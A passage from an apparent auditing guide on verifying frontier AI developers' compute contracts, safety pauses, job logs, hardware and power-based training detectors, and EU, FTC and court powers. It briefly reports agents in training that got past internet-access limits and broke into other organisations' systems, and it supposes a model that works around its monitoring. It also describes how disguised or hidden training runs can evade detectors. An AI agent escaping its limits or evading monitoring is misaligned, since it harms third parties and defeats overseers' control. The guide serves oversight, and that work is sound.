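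An argument that the fee is owed anyway, so the contract can't affect the decision, would go too far. If the developer could stop paying as soon as it stopped using the machines, it would save the price, p, for each hour of the pause. The pause would then cost

h × (v − p)

which is 33.6 million × $0.50 = $16.8 million. So take-or-pay makes this pause $50.4 million more expensive than it would be under a flexible contract. The difference shrinks as the developer finds better uses for the idle machines, and it disappears if the other work is worth at least $2.50 an hour.

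At a company short of computing capacity, the other work may well be worth that much. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, and customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If Anthropic paused a training run, it could presumably switch some of the chips to paying users. A pause might even bring in money at first, although delaying the next model could cost more later.

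If a developer says it could pause training and use the chips to serve customers instead, the auditor should ask which workloads could move and whether staff have ever moved them. The switch may take engineers several days, and some safety concerns would rule out both uses.

### Pressure from cash, loans and release dates

A developer that could afford the lost hours may still run short of cash. The example developer has revenue of $600 million a year, or $50 million a month, but its rent averages $180 million a month, so it must be paying most of the rent with money from investors or lenders. If they expect a new model to be on sale before they provide more, a two-week delay could matter far more than the $84 million in rent on idle chips.

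Anthropic is in a much stronger position in the short term, and a lack of cash is unlikely to stop it from pausing for a few weeks. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. At that rate, its reserves would cover these payments for nearly two years without any revenue, though it has other costs too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it then received about $79.4 billion from its share sale.

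Anthropic's long-term position is less secure because its total commitments are almost seven times its reserves, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. If a safety delay lets a rival release a better model first, Anthropic may lose customers and still be unable to reduce its compute payments.

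A loan agreement can let the lender demand repayment if a release is late. Suppose a bank lends the example developer $300 million on condition that version 4 is on sale by day 110. Managers planned to release it on day 100, but the 14-day pause moves the release to day 114, so the bank can demand its money back. A manager deciding whether to pause will probably worry more about repaying the $300 million than about the idle chips. An auditor who read only the rental agreement would miss this reason to avoid a pause.

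Conditions on some of Anthropic's financing could have a similar effect. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of *convertible notes*, loans that the lender can exchange for shares, to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate on them rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic had issued the full amount, the extra four percentage points would cost $1.68 billion a year. Delaying a model could reduce revenue enough to trigger the increase, but how likely that is depends on the revenue target and its deadline.

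Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a computing-capacity milestone. Pausing a training run could delay an instalment if the milestone depends on how much Anthropic uses the machines, but might have no effect if it depends on how many are installed. The auditor should read the definition of each milestone and check whether a safety pause extends the deadline.

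Suppliers also have lenders. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that data-centre companies finance their buildings on the strength of the tenant's promise to pay. A provider might therefore need its bank's permission to let a customer defer two weeks' rent. The example developer should ask about this before it signs, because there will be no time to get a bank's consent on day 40.

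### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some training in 2026. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access.

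Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

These pauses are good evidence that developers can pause despite large compute commitments. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon began in April and May 2026, so both were in effect when it paused. OpenAI had signed its deals with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave about a year earlier.

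The pauses are much weaker evidence that the commitments put no pressure on managers. Neither company has published what its pause cost or how many chips stood idle. In August, both had plenty of other work for the chips, so the pauses may have cost fairly little. OpenAI's September pause was a harder test because it also covered some evaluations and some use of finished models, leaving fewer ways to use the chips. Both companies were also under public scrutiny after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and a developer that found a problem privately might behave differently.

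The public hears about pauses that happened, but rarely about any that managers rejected or cut short. To find those at the example developer, the auditor should ask for every proposal to pause or delay in the past two years, with the finance department's cost estimate and the reason for each decision. If staff asked for a ten-day pause, got three days and then found the same fault again, the compute bill may have affected safety even though the developer did pause.

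Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. Zvi is more sceptical in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluding from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. He also thinks it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The two views are compatible, since a company could fix faults in its own models before release and still refuse to slow down while its rivals carry on. An auditor can test only Amodei's promise, by comparing it with the contracts and with past decisions.

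### Terms that would preserve the freedom to pause

A developer can negotiate for terms that make a safety pause cheaper, and an auditor can recommend them for the next contract.

- **Deferral** lets the developer use paused hours later. It needs a date by which the provider must supply them. The example developer's later letter allows it to move five days "subject to availability", which is worthless because none will be available.
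- **Resale** lets the developer rent its idle hours to someone else, or requires the provider to try to do so and pass on the money. If the provider resold all 33.6 million hours at $1.50, the developer would recover $50.4 million.
- **Reassignment** lets the developer use the machines for safety tests, repairs or serving customers, and counts that work towards any minimum.
- **A safety extension in the loan** moves release dates and revenue targets back by the length of a documented pause.

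Resale is often practical when chips are scarce. One cloud company told the FTC that it took little risk in building machines for its AI partner because it could resell them or use them itself. In that case the provider got the benefit, but a developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a share of it.

Providers can reasonably object that a customer might call any pause a safety pause just to save money. The contract could limit deferral to, say, 14 days in each 90 and require a signed record of the safety concern. An independent auditor could confirm that the record was genuine without showing the provider the details.

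The FTC study describes real contracts with something close to reassignment, since developers could spend their committed money on many kinds of work. The SpaceX agreements include an early exit. Public accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's deals don't mention deferral, resale by the developer or an extension for safety pauses. This is only weak evidence that the contracts lack these terms, because reporters were covering a 335-page prospectus, mostly for investors, and a prospectus only summarises the contracts. An auditor who has the contracts should search for these terms and report whether they exist.

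## Checking how much compute was used, where and for what

The example developer pays for all 216 million accelerator-hours whether or not it uses them, so the auditor can't tell from the bill what the developer did with the machines. To find out, the auditor has to estimate how much computation the machines delivered and then account for how it was used.

### Converting hours into operations

An *accelerator-hour* is one accelerator available for one hour, whether or not it does any work. A chip's *peak speed* is the most arithmetic operations it can do per second, which is 10¹⁵ for the example developer's chips. Training never reaches this speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

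The total, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

FLOP = accelerators × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

At 40% utilisation, the 90-day rental delivers

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that cloud providers use this formula to report large customers' computing to US export authorities. If nobody measured utilisation, the provider would assume a default figure for it or infer total computing from the power the chips drew.

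An auditor can easily make two mistakes in this calculation. The first is to use the "GPU utilisation" figure that monitoring software often reports, which is the share of time the chip was doing anything at all. Putting a figure of 95% into the formula would give 7.4 × 10²⁶, more than twice the likely total. The second is to use the wrong peak speed, which depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the auditor should check which kind the developer used.

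For a declared training run, the usual approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active parameters are the ones it uses on each token. Some models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Predicting a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for this multiplier.

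The example developer declares one run, of a model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

That leaves 1.9 × 10²⁶ to explain. If average utilisation was really 30%, the machines delivered only 2.3 × 10²⁶, and the remainder falls to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Either remainder is large enough for a second model above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. At 28% utilisation the remainder would be 9.8 × 10²⁵, just too small. The auditor therefore can't determine whether there was a second model by guessing the utilisation, and needs the job logs.

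A second model wouldn't change whether the developer needs an audit, since the declared model already puts the developer over the threshold. But the developer's safety framework would presumably have to cover the second model too.

### Reconciling the job logs

The auditor starts with the provider's allocation log, which shows which machines the provider assigned to the developer and when. This log should match the contract and the bill, except for machines that were under repair. The auditor next checks the developer's job log, where scheduling software records each time a piece of work starts or stops. The auditor can then compare the largest jobs with the training configurations and the declared run.

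According to the job log, the declared run took 83.3 million accelerator-hours. Its utilisation was therefore

1.2 × 10²⁶ / (83.3 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 40%

Calculating utilisation from the logged hours helps check the declaration. If the log showed only 50 million hours, utilisation would be an implausibly high 67%, and part of the run would probably have taken place on other machines. If it showed 200 million hours, utilisation would be 17%, and the developer might have trained on more tokens than it declared.

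The fictional log accounts for the rental as follows. The third column gives what the hours could have delivered at 40% utilisation.

| Use | Million accelerator-hours | FLOP at 40% | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 83.3 | 1.20 × 10²⁶ | Training configuration, saved versions, token counts |
| Experiments | 72.0 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Configurations and results of the largest jobs |
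| Failed runs and debugging | 16.0 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Error messages and restart records |
| Customer use | 20.0 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | Request counts and customer bills |
| Idle or under repair | 12.0 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Power records and repair tickets |
| Unexplained | 12.7 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | None yet |

The unexplained hours are too few to have trained another model above the threshold, but the hours logged as experiments are not. At 40% utilisation they could hide a run of 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 30% one of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So the auditor shouldn't accept "experiments" as an explanation without examining the jobs themselves. The auditor can sort them by size and read the configurations of the largest. The auditor can also check whether any job started from weights that another job had saved, because a series of modest jobs can add up to one long training run.

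Using a large share of compute for experiments isn't suspicious in itself. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that 71% of the compute for Moshi, a speech model from a small French lab, went on designing the model and tuning its settings. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and training the final models took less than 4%. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run probably divides its compute very differently, so these figures are only a reason to expect that much of the compute will fall outside the declared run.

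The example developer's contract permits only training and testing, so using these machines to serve customers for 20 million hours looks like a breach, which may give the provider grounds to suspend the account.

Chips can do more operations than the formula for a declared run predicts, because they often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. By the same ratio, the example developer's declared run could account for 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the chips. Hardware counters include the repeated work, so an auditor who takes the total from them has to allow for that work in the declared run as well.

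Honest developers also lose records. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) describes about 25 training runs for software that reads chemical diagrams. It omits utilisation because calculating it would require a verified count of the accelerators and a consistent definition of useful work. Some of the early runs also have no surviving time logs. An auditor who finds gaps like these should ask the compute provider for its own copies of the records before suspecting concealment.

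The auditor has to repeat these checks for each computing account in the dependency register, since a developer could run part of a model's training with a second provider. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers should share information to catch customers who split their work, but no such system exists yet. For now, the payments ledger is the best place to look for an account missing from the register.

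### Verifying a claimed pause

Auditors can use the same records to test a developer's claim that it paused training. Suppose the example developer says it stopped all training for 14 days from day 40. The auditor should first establish what "all training" includes. OpenAI's August pause, for instance, covered only part of the training of its latest models.

The job log should show the main run stopping on day 40 and restarting on day 54. Training software numbers its steps. If the last version saved before the pause was from step 410,000, the run should restart from that step, using a file with the same hash. If it restarts from step 430,000, somebody continued the training elsewhere.

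The auditor then has to account for the 33.6 million accelerator-hours in between. Suppose the log shows 9 million hours of safety tests and 24.6 million idle hours. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so the provider's power records should show a large drop. If they don't, the log is wrong or incomplete.

Even if only a tenth of the machines kept training during the pause, at 40% utilisation they would deliver 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 14 days, which is plenty for a round of fine-tuning. A drop in total power could easily hide this, so the auditor should also read the configurations of the jobs that ran in that time. Bills from other providers for those two weeks would show whether the work moved there.

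Logs are better evidence if the developer couldn't have edited them afterwards. The developer could send the auditor a hash of each day's job log that day, and the auditor could later check it against the full log. A matching hash doesn't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them, so the auditor still needs to compare the log with the provider's records.

### What a service-organisation report covers

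When a large cloud provider offers a report in place of an inspection, it is usually a *service-organisation report*. The provider hires an auditor to examine its controls and gives the report to many customers, so they don't each have to send their own inspector.

In the United States these are called SOC reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts, which may include how the provider measures usage and prepares bills. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Both come in two types. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually six months to a year.

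A Type 2 report could give the example developer's auditor some confidence in the provider's allocation log and in the locks on the building. It wouldn't include the developer's own compute hours or show what the developer trained. The auditor should also check that the report covers the service the developer used, because the provider may have opened the data centre with the new accelerators after the provider's own auditor set the scope.

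Many reports leave out subcontractors. Under the *carve-out* method, the provider's auditor names the subcontractor and describes what it does but doesn't test its controls. If the example developer's provider rents its building from a property company, the report may say nothing useful about who can walk in. The developer's auditor would then need the property company's own report. (Under the less common *inclusive* method, the provider's auditor tests the subcontractor as well.)

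The report's dates may not match the rental's either. If the rental runs from 1 August to 29 October and the report covers the year to 30 September, the report leaves out the last 29 days of the rental. Providers often fill such a gap with a *bridge letter*, in which managers state that they know of no important changes since the period ended, but nobody independent tests that statement. The auditor can wait for the next report or ask directly for evidence about October, starting with any change to the system that records usage.

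Most reports also list what customers must do for the controls to work, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. The developer's auditor has to test these steps, because the provider's auditor didn't. The individual test results in the report are also worth reading closely, because the overall opinion can be favourable even when several tests failed, and one of those may concern access to customers' stored weights.

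### Technical tests of what the chips did

Researchers are trying to verify compute use from measurements instead of paperwork. Some of the tools are on the market, but they can check only fairly simple facts.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lists chips and records their utilisation, power use and temperature. Nvidia says it is free for owners, operators and cloud customers, so the example developer could install it if its contract allows. The tool also offers *attestation*, in which each chip uses a built-in key to sign a report showing that it is genuine and its basic software is unaltered. An auditor could use this to count the chips without relying on the provider's list. Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation. It also doesn't show what a chip was calculating, so a genuine chip with unaltered software could still be training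 an undeclared model.

*Workload classification* aims to infer what a chip is being used for from its pattern of activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Against the hardest disguises, which were not in its training data, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

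These results hold only if the counter readings are genuine, and someone who controls the machine's software could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that a reliable system would need protected counters, signed readings and monitoring software that nobody can replace. Customers who rent whole machines often control most of the software on them, so the example developer's auditor can't assume these protections are in place. The experiments were also small, using at most eight chips at a time.

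A power meter outside the operator's control avoids false readings. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a main training run. It still detected every run when training made up only a fifth of the load. That is encouraging for the example developer, whose declared run takes about 39% of its accelerator-hours. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, so monthly or hourly electricity records would not be enough.

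Such a meter could help to check a pause, but the auditor should expect false alarms. Fourteen days contain 4,032 five-minute recordings, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per recording would go off about 40 times even if nobody trained anything. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day, they caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In a small experiment, that disguise increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

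All the power traces came from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet tried the detector on a real data centre. It detects a regular rhythm in power use, so repetitive computing other than training can also set it off. An auditor could use a positive result as a reason to ask for the job log covering those hours, but not as proof that the developer broke its promise.

A *proof of training* would let the auditor check that a declared run really produced the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed a method based on repeating parts of the run:

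1. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, with a record of the data it used between them.
2. The auditor picks a few intervals at random.
3. Somebody repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the saved versions.

Repeating a thousandth of the example developer's declared run would take 83,300 accelerator-hours, or about $208,000 at $2.50 each, which is affordable for an audit of this size. But the method isn't ready. Chips often give slightly different results when repeating the same calculation, so the auditor has to accept near-matches, and researchers later found ways to forge records that pass. Repeating parts of the declared run also can't reveal a second run that the developer never mentioned.

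To prove that no other run took place, a developer would have to account for all its computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue a secure receipt for each piece of work. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity and none is for training, the developer has shown, without revealing its other work, that it paused training. This works like reconciling job logs, but with better evidence, and it would require chips with particular security features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that checks built into chips offer the most transparency about how the chips are used, but face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and that insecure chips may need replacing. Auditors in 2026 or 2027 will have to rely mostly on logs.

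### When location or ownership affects supply

Export controls can cut off a developer's compute even if the developer has done nothing wrong. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, which it denied. Months earlier, a landlord in Malaysia had ended Megaspeed's contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A customer relying on those machines during a safety investigation would have had to find others.

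Who owns the developer can matter too. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in other countries. If a Chinese company bought the example developer, the provider might have to end the rental. The auditor should therefore record who owns each company and where the machines are.

Supply can also stop for a whole region. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A halt would probably do little harm to a rental already under way, because few chips need replacing. In one study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% of chips a year. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would need about 111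 replacements in 90 days. A halt would matter much more if the developer were counting on new machines to retrain a model.

To check that chips are where the contract says, an auditor can visit and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the provider's inventory. But a 2026 US indictment alleges that people linked to the server maker Super Micro fooled inspectors with non-working replicas carrying copied serial numbers, while the real servers had gone to China. The auditor should therefore also ask staff to switch on the sampled machines and, where the chips support it, have them sign a challenge that the auditor chooses on the day.

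A remote location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a genuine reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. Researchers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips. However, Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators can distort the delays and that anyone who takes over the measuring server can fake the result. The method also can't find chips that are in a warehouse or on a ship.

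Nvidia already offers location checks through its Fleet Intelligence tool. On 30 November it said that rental companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must use the tool, which by then covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The example developer alone rents about that many. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool, so the auditor should ask the provider for the records rather than assume Nvidia has checked them.

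## What public authorities can compel from developers and suppliers

If the example developer's cloud provider refuses to give the auditor its allocation and power records, the developer's inspection clause doesn't help, because it covers only security controls. Several public authorities could order the developer to answer, and some could order the provider to. But they act for their own purposes, and none has to take up an auditor's request or share what it learns.

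| Authority | Whom it can order to answer | What it can demand | Grounds | If they refuse | Whether the auditor sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU | Documents, information, access to the model | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risk | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the developer shares it |
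| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Most companies, including suppliers | Documents, written answers, testimony | A study of an industry, or possible unfair or deceptive practices | A court order, then penalties for contempt | Only if the FTC publishes it or the company shares it |
| US court in a civil case | Both sides, and outsiders by subpoena | Documents, data, testimony, inspections | Relevance to a claim or defence, at a reasonable cost | Sanctions or contempt | Only if it enters the public record or the court allows it |
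| Committee of the US Congress | Almost anyone in the United States | Documents and testimony | A legislative purpose | Prosecution or a civil lawsuit | If the committee publishes it |

The auditor can still benefit indirectly, because a developer that has answered an official demand has already collected the documents and can normally show the auditor its own copies. The auditor should ask for every such demand from the past two years, with the replies. The replies are often better evidence than what the developer tells the auditor, because the developer could face a fine or prosecution for misleading an authority.

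### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Until August 2026, European officials could examine frontier models only if developers let them. Earlier in the year OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act gives the Commission four main powers:

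- Under Article 91, in the European Commission's text of the Act, it can request documents and information from a model's provider.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks across the EU.
- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
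- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access.

For a company with a turnover of €600 million, 3% is €18 million, so that would be the maximum fine.

All four powers apply to the model's provider. The example developer is a provider if it sells its model in the EU, but its newspaper group and its cloud company are not. Google is both a cloud company and a model provider, so the Commission could use these powers to question Google about Gemini, but not to demand records about a customer that rents Google's machines.

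The Commission can still learn a good deal about suppliers from the developer. The Act requires most providers to keep documentation on where their training data came from and the computation they used. If this documentation didn't show whether the example developer had complied, the Commission could ask for the archive licence or the compute contract. It would have to explain why it needed them, and it might struggle to connect a contract's effect on a future pause to a specific duty.

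Evaluations can give authorities access to much more than documents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request source code, weights, internal access like an employee's, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

The requirement to give access to hosting infrastructure is the part of these rules that comes closest to covering cloud providers. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A confidentiality clause in the cloud contract looks like such a constraint, so the developer would have to get the provider's consent or risk a fine. But the requirement covers only the machines that host the model, which may be in a different building from the ones that trained it.

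The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other providers in at least the previous 12 months, so an auditor whom the developer pays every year is a poor candidate.

The developer's auditor probably couldn't use the Commission's file either. A developer can see the file only after the Commission sends it preliminary findings. Even then, only named outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the unredacted documents, and they may use those documents only in the same proceedings or related ones. An auditor who joined as one of the developer's technical experts might be able to read the evidence, but couldn't use it in the audit report.

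### EU inspections and complaints about suppliers

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 strengthened the AI Office's powers over some AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots. These powers cover products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. Article 75a, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can also order a company to retain data, and it can appoint outside auditors to help it monitor compliance.

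Officials can use these powers against "operators", which include a system's provider, its distributors and businesses that use it. Renting out accelerators doesn't make a company an operator. Officials may enter only the operator's premises in the EU, and it isn't clear whether that includes a hall in someone else's data centre. If the example developer trained its model in Texas, officials couldn't enter the site at all.

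A company that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the European Commission under Article 89 that the model's provider has broken the rules, including the duty to give certain information to such companies. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out how. If the example developer licensed a base model and its owner refused to supply the documentation that the Act requires, the auditor could suggest a complaint. The Commission doesn't have to act on it, and an investigation could take longer than the audit. Complaining could also damage the relationship with the supplier, so a developer with no alternative supplier may prefer not to complain.

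### The first EU requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so 29 August may be the date of the announcement. By 1 September the Commission had confirmed that more than 30 companies were involved, without naming them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

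One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor held informal talks with the AI Office were separately asked for the summary and an explanation of how they complied with EU copyright rules. An auditor of one of these companies should ask for its reply, which may describe datasets missing from the dependency register.

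Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI *system*, but Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any Article 91 request about a *model*, so a developer would be unwise to ignore one because of its title.

The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that it had sent them the previous Friday, though Bloomberg dates the Commission's approach to the companies to October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned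 of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That is a good reason to want a supplier's records as well, since a developer can only disclose what it knows.

The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers. By early December, it had announced no fine or evaluation of either company's models.

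The two companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

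The same dispute could arise at the example developer. On day 40, the model that works around its monitoring isn't on sale anywhere. If the exclusion applies, the Commission may be unable to demand the logs when they would be most useful.

### What the FTC can demand

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can directly order a supplier to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect the supplier of breaking the law. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the agency sent compulsory orders to the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft and to the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. FTC staff could therefore compare a developer's account of a contract with the cloud company's, which an auditor can do only if the supplier cooperates.

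The FTC's study is the best existing precedent for examining compute suppliers, but it was slow and small. The FTC published it a year after issuing the orders. The agency also tends to send such orders to fewer than ten companies, because asking ten or more the same questions normally requires approval from the White House budget office. That is enough to cover the largest cloud companies, but not the hundreds of publishers and contractors that supply training data.

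To investigate possible lawbreaking, the FTC can send a *civil investigative demand*, a type of subpoena, to anyone who may have relevant documents or information, including a supplier that has done nothing wrong. The recipient can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and a recipient that ignores the court's order can be penalized for contempt.

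In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, two weeks after confirming that it was investigating AI companies. It wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also wants marketing materials and plans to seek testimony from top executives.

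CBS News and Engadget both report that a source told Axios that demands to third parties would follow. CBS News calls these "third-party organizations", whereas Engadget calls them AI companies, so it isn't clear whether they include cloud providers. Keith (2026) explains in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the investigation is about risks to consumers, not the partnerships that the FTC studied earlier. FTC staff might therefore ask a cloud provider when an agent escaped from its machines, but they would have less reason to ask what the developer pays for idle machines.

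The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential, so a settlement could be more useful to auditors. The FTC's privacy and data-security settlements often require a company to hire an independent assessor every two years. In a similar order against an AI developer, the FTC could give the assessor a right to see supplier contracts.

### Discovery in lawsuits

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can use *discovery* to demand documents and data from the other, question witnesses under oath, and inspect property. The evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the cost of producing it must be proportionate to the case. A judge can penalise a party that refuses, for example by telling the jury to treat a disputed fact as established.

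The copyright cases against OpenAI show how litigants can inspect training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of a group of authors inspect its data at its office. They had to use a secured computer without internet access, leave phones and cameras outside, and keep training data out of their notes. OpenAI gave the New York Times and the Daily News virtual machines, which are computers operated remotely, to search the data and store results.

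The newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that their team had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where their articles had gone. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested and denied that any evidence was lost.

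An auditor who inspects data on a developer's machines could have the same problem. The auditor should agree in advance on who may change their settings, and save a hashed copy of the search results every day where the developer can't alter it.

Either side can also subpoena someone outside the case. If the newspaper group sued the example developer over undeleted copies of its archive, it could subpoena the cloud provider for storage and access records. The provider could object that the request was too broad or too expensive, and a judge can make the newspaper group pay some of the cost. The provider might also refuse to hand over the stored files themselves, because the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, restricts what such companies may release in a civil case. The newspaper group would then have to get the files from the developer.

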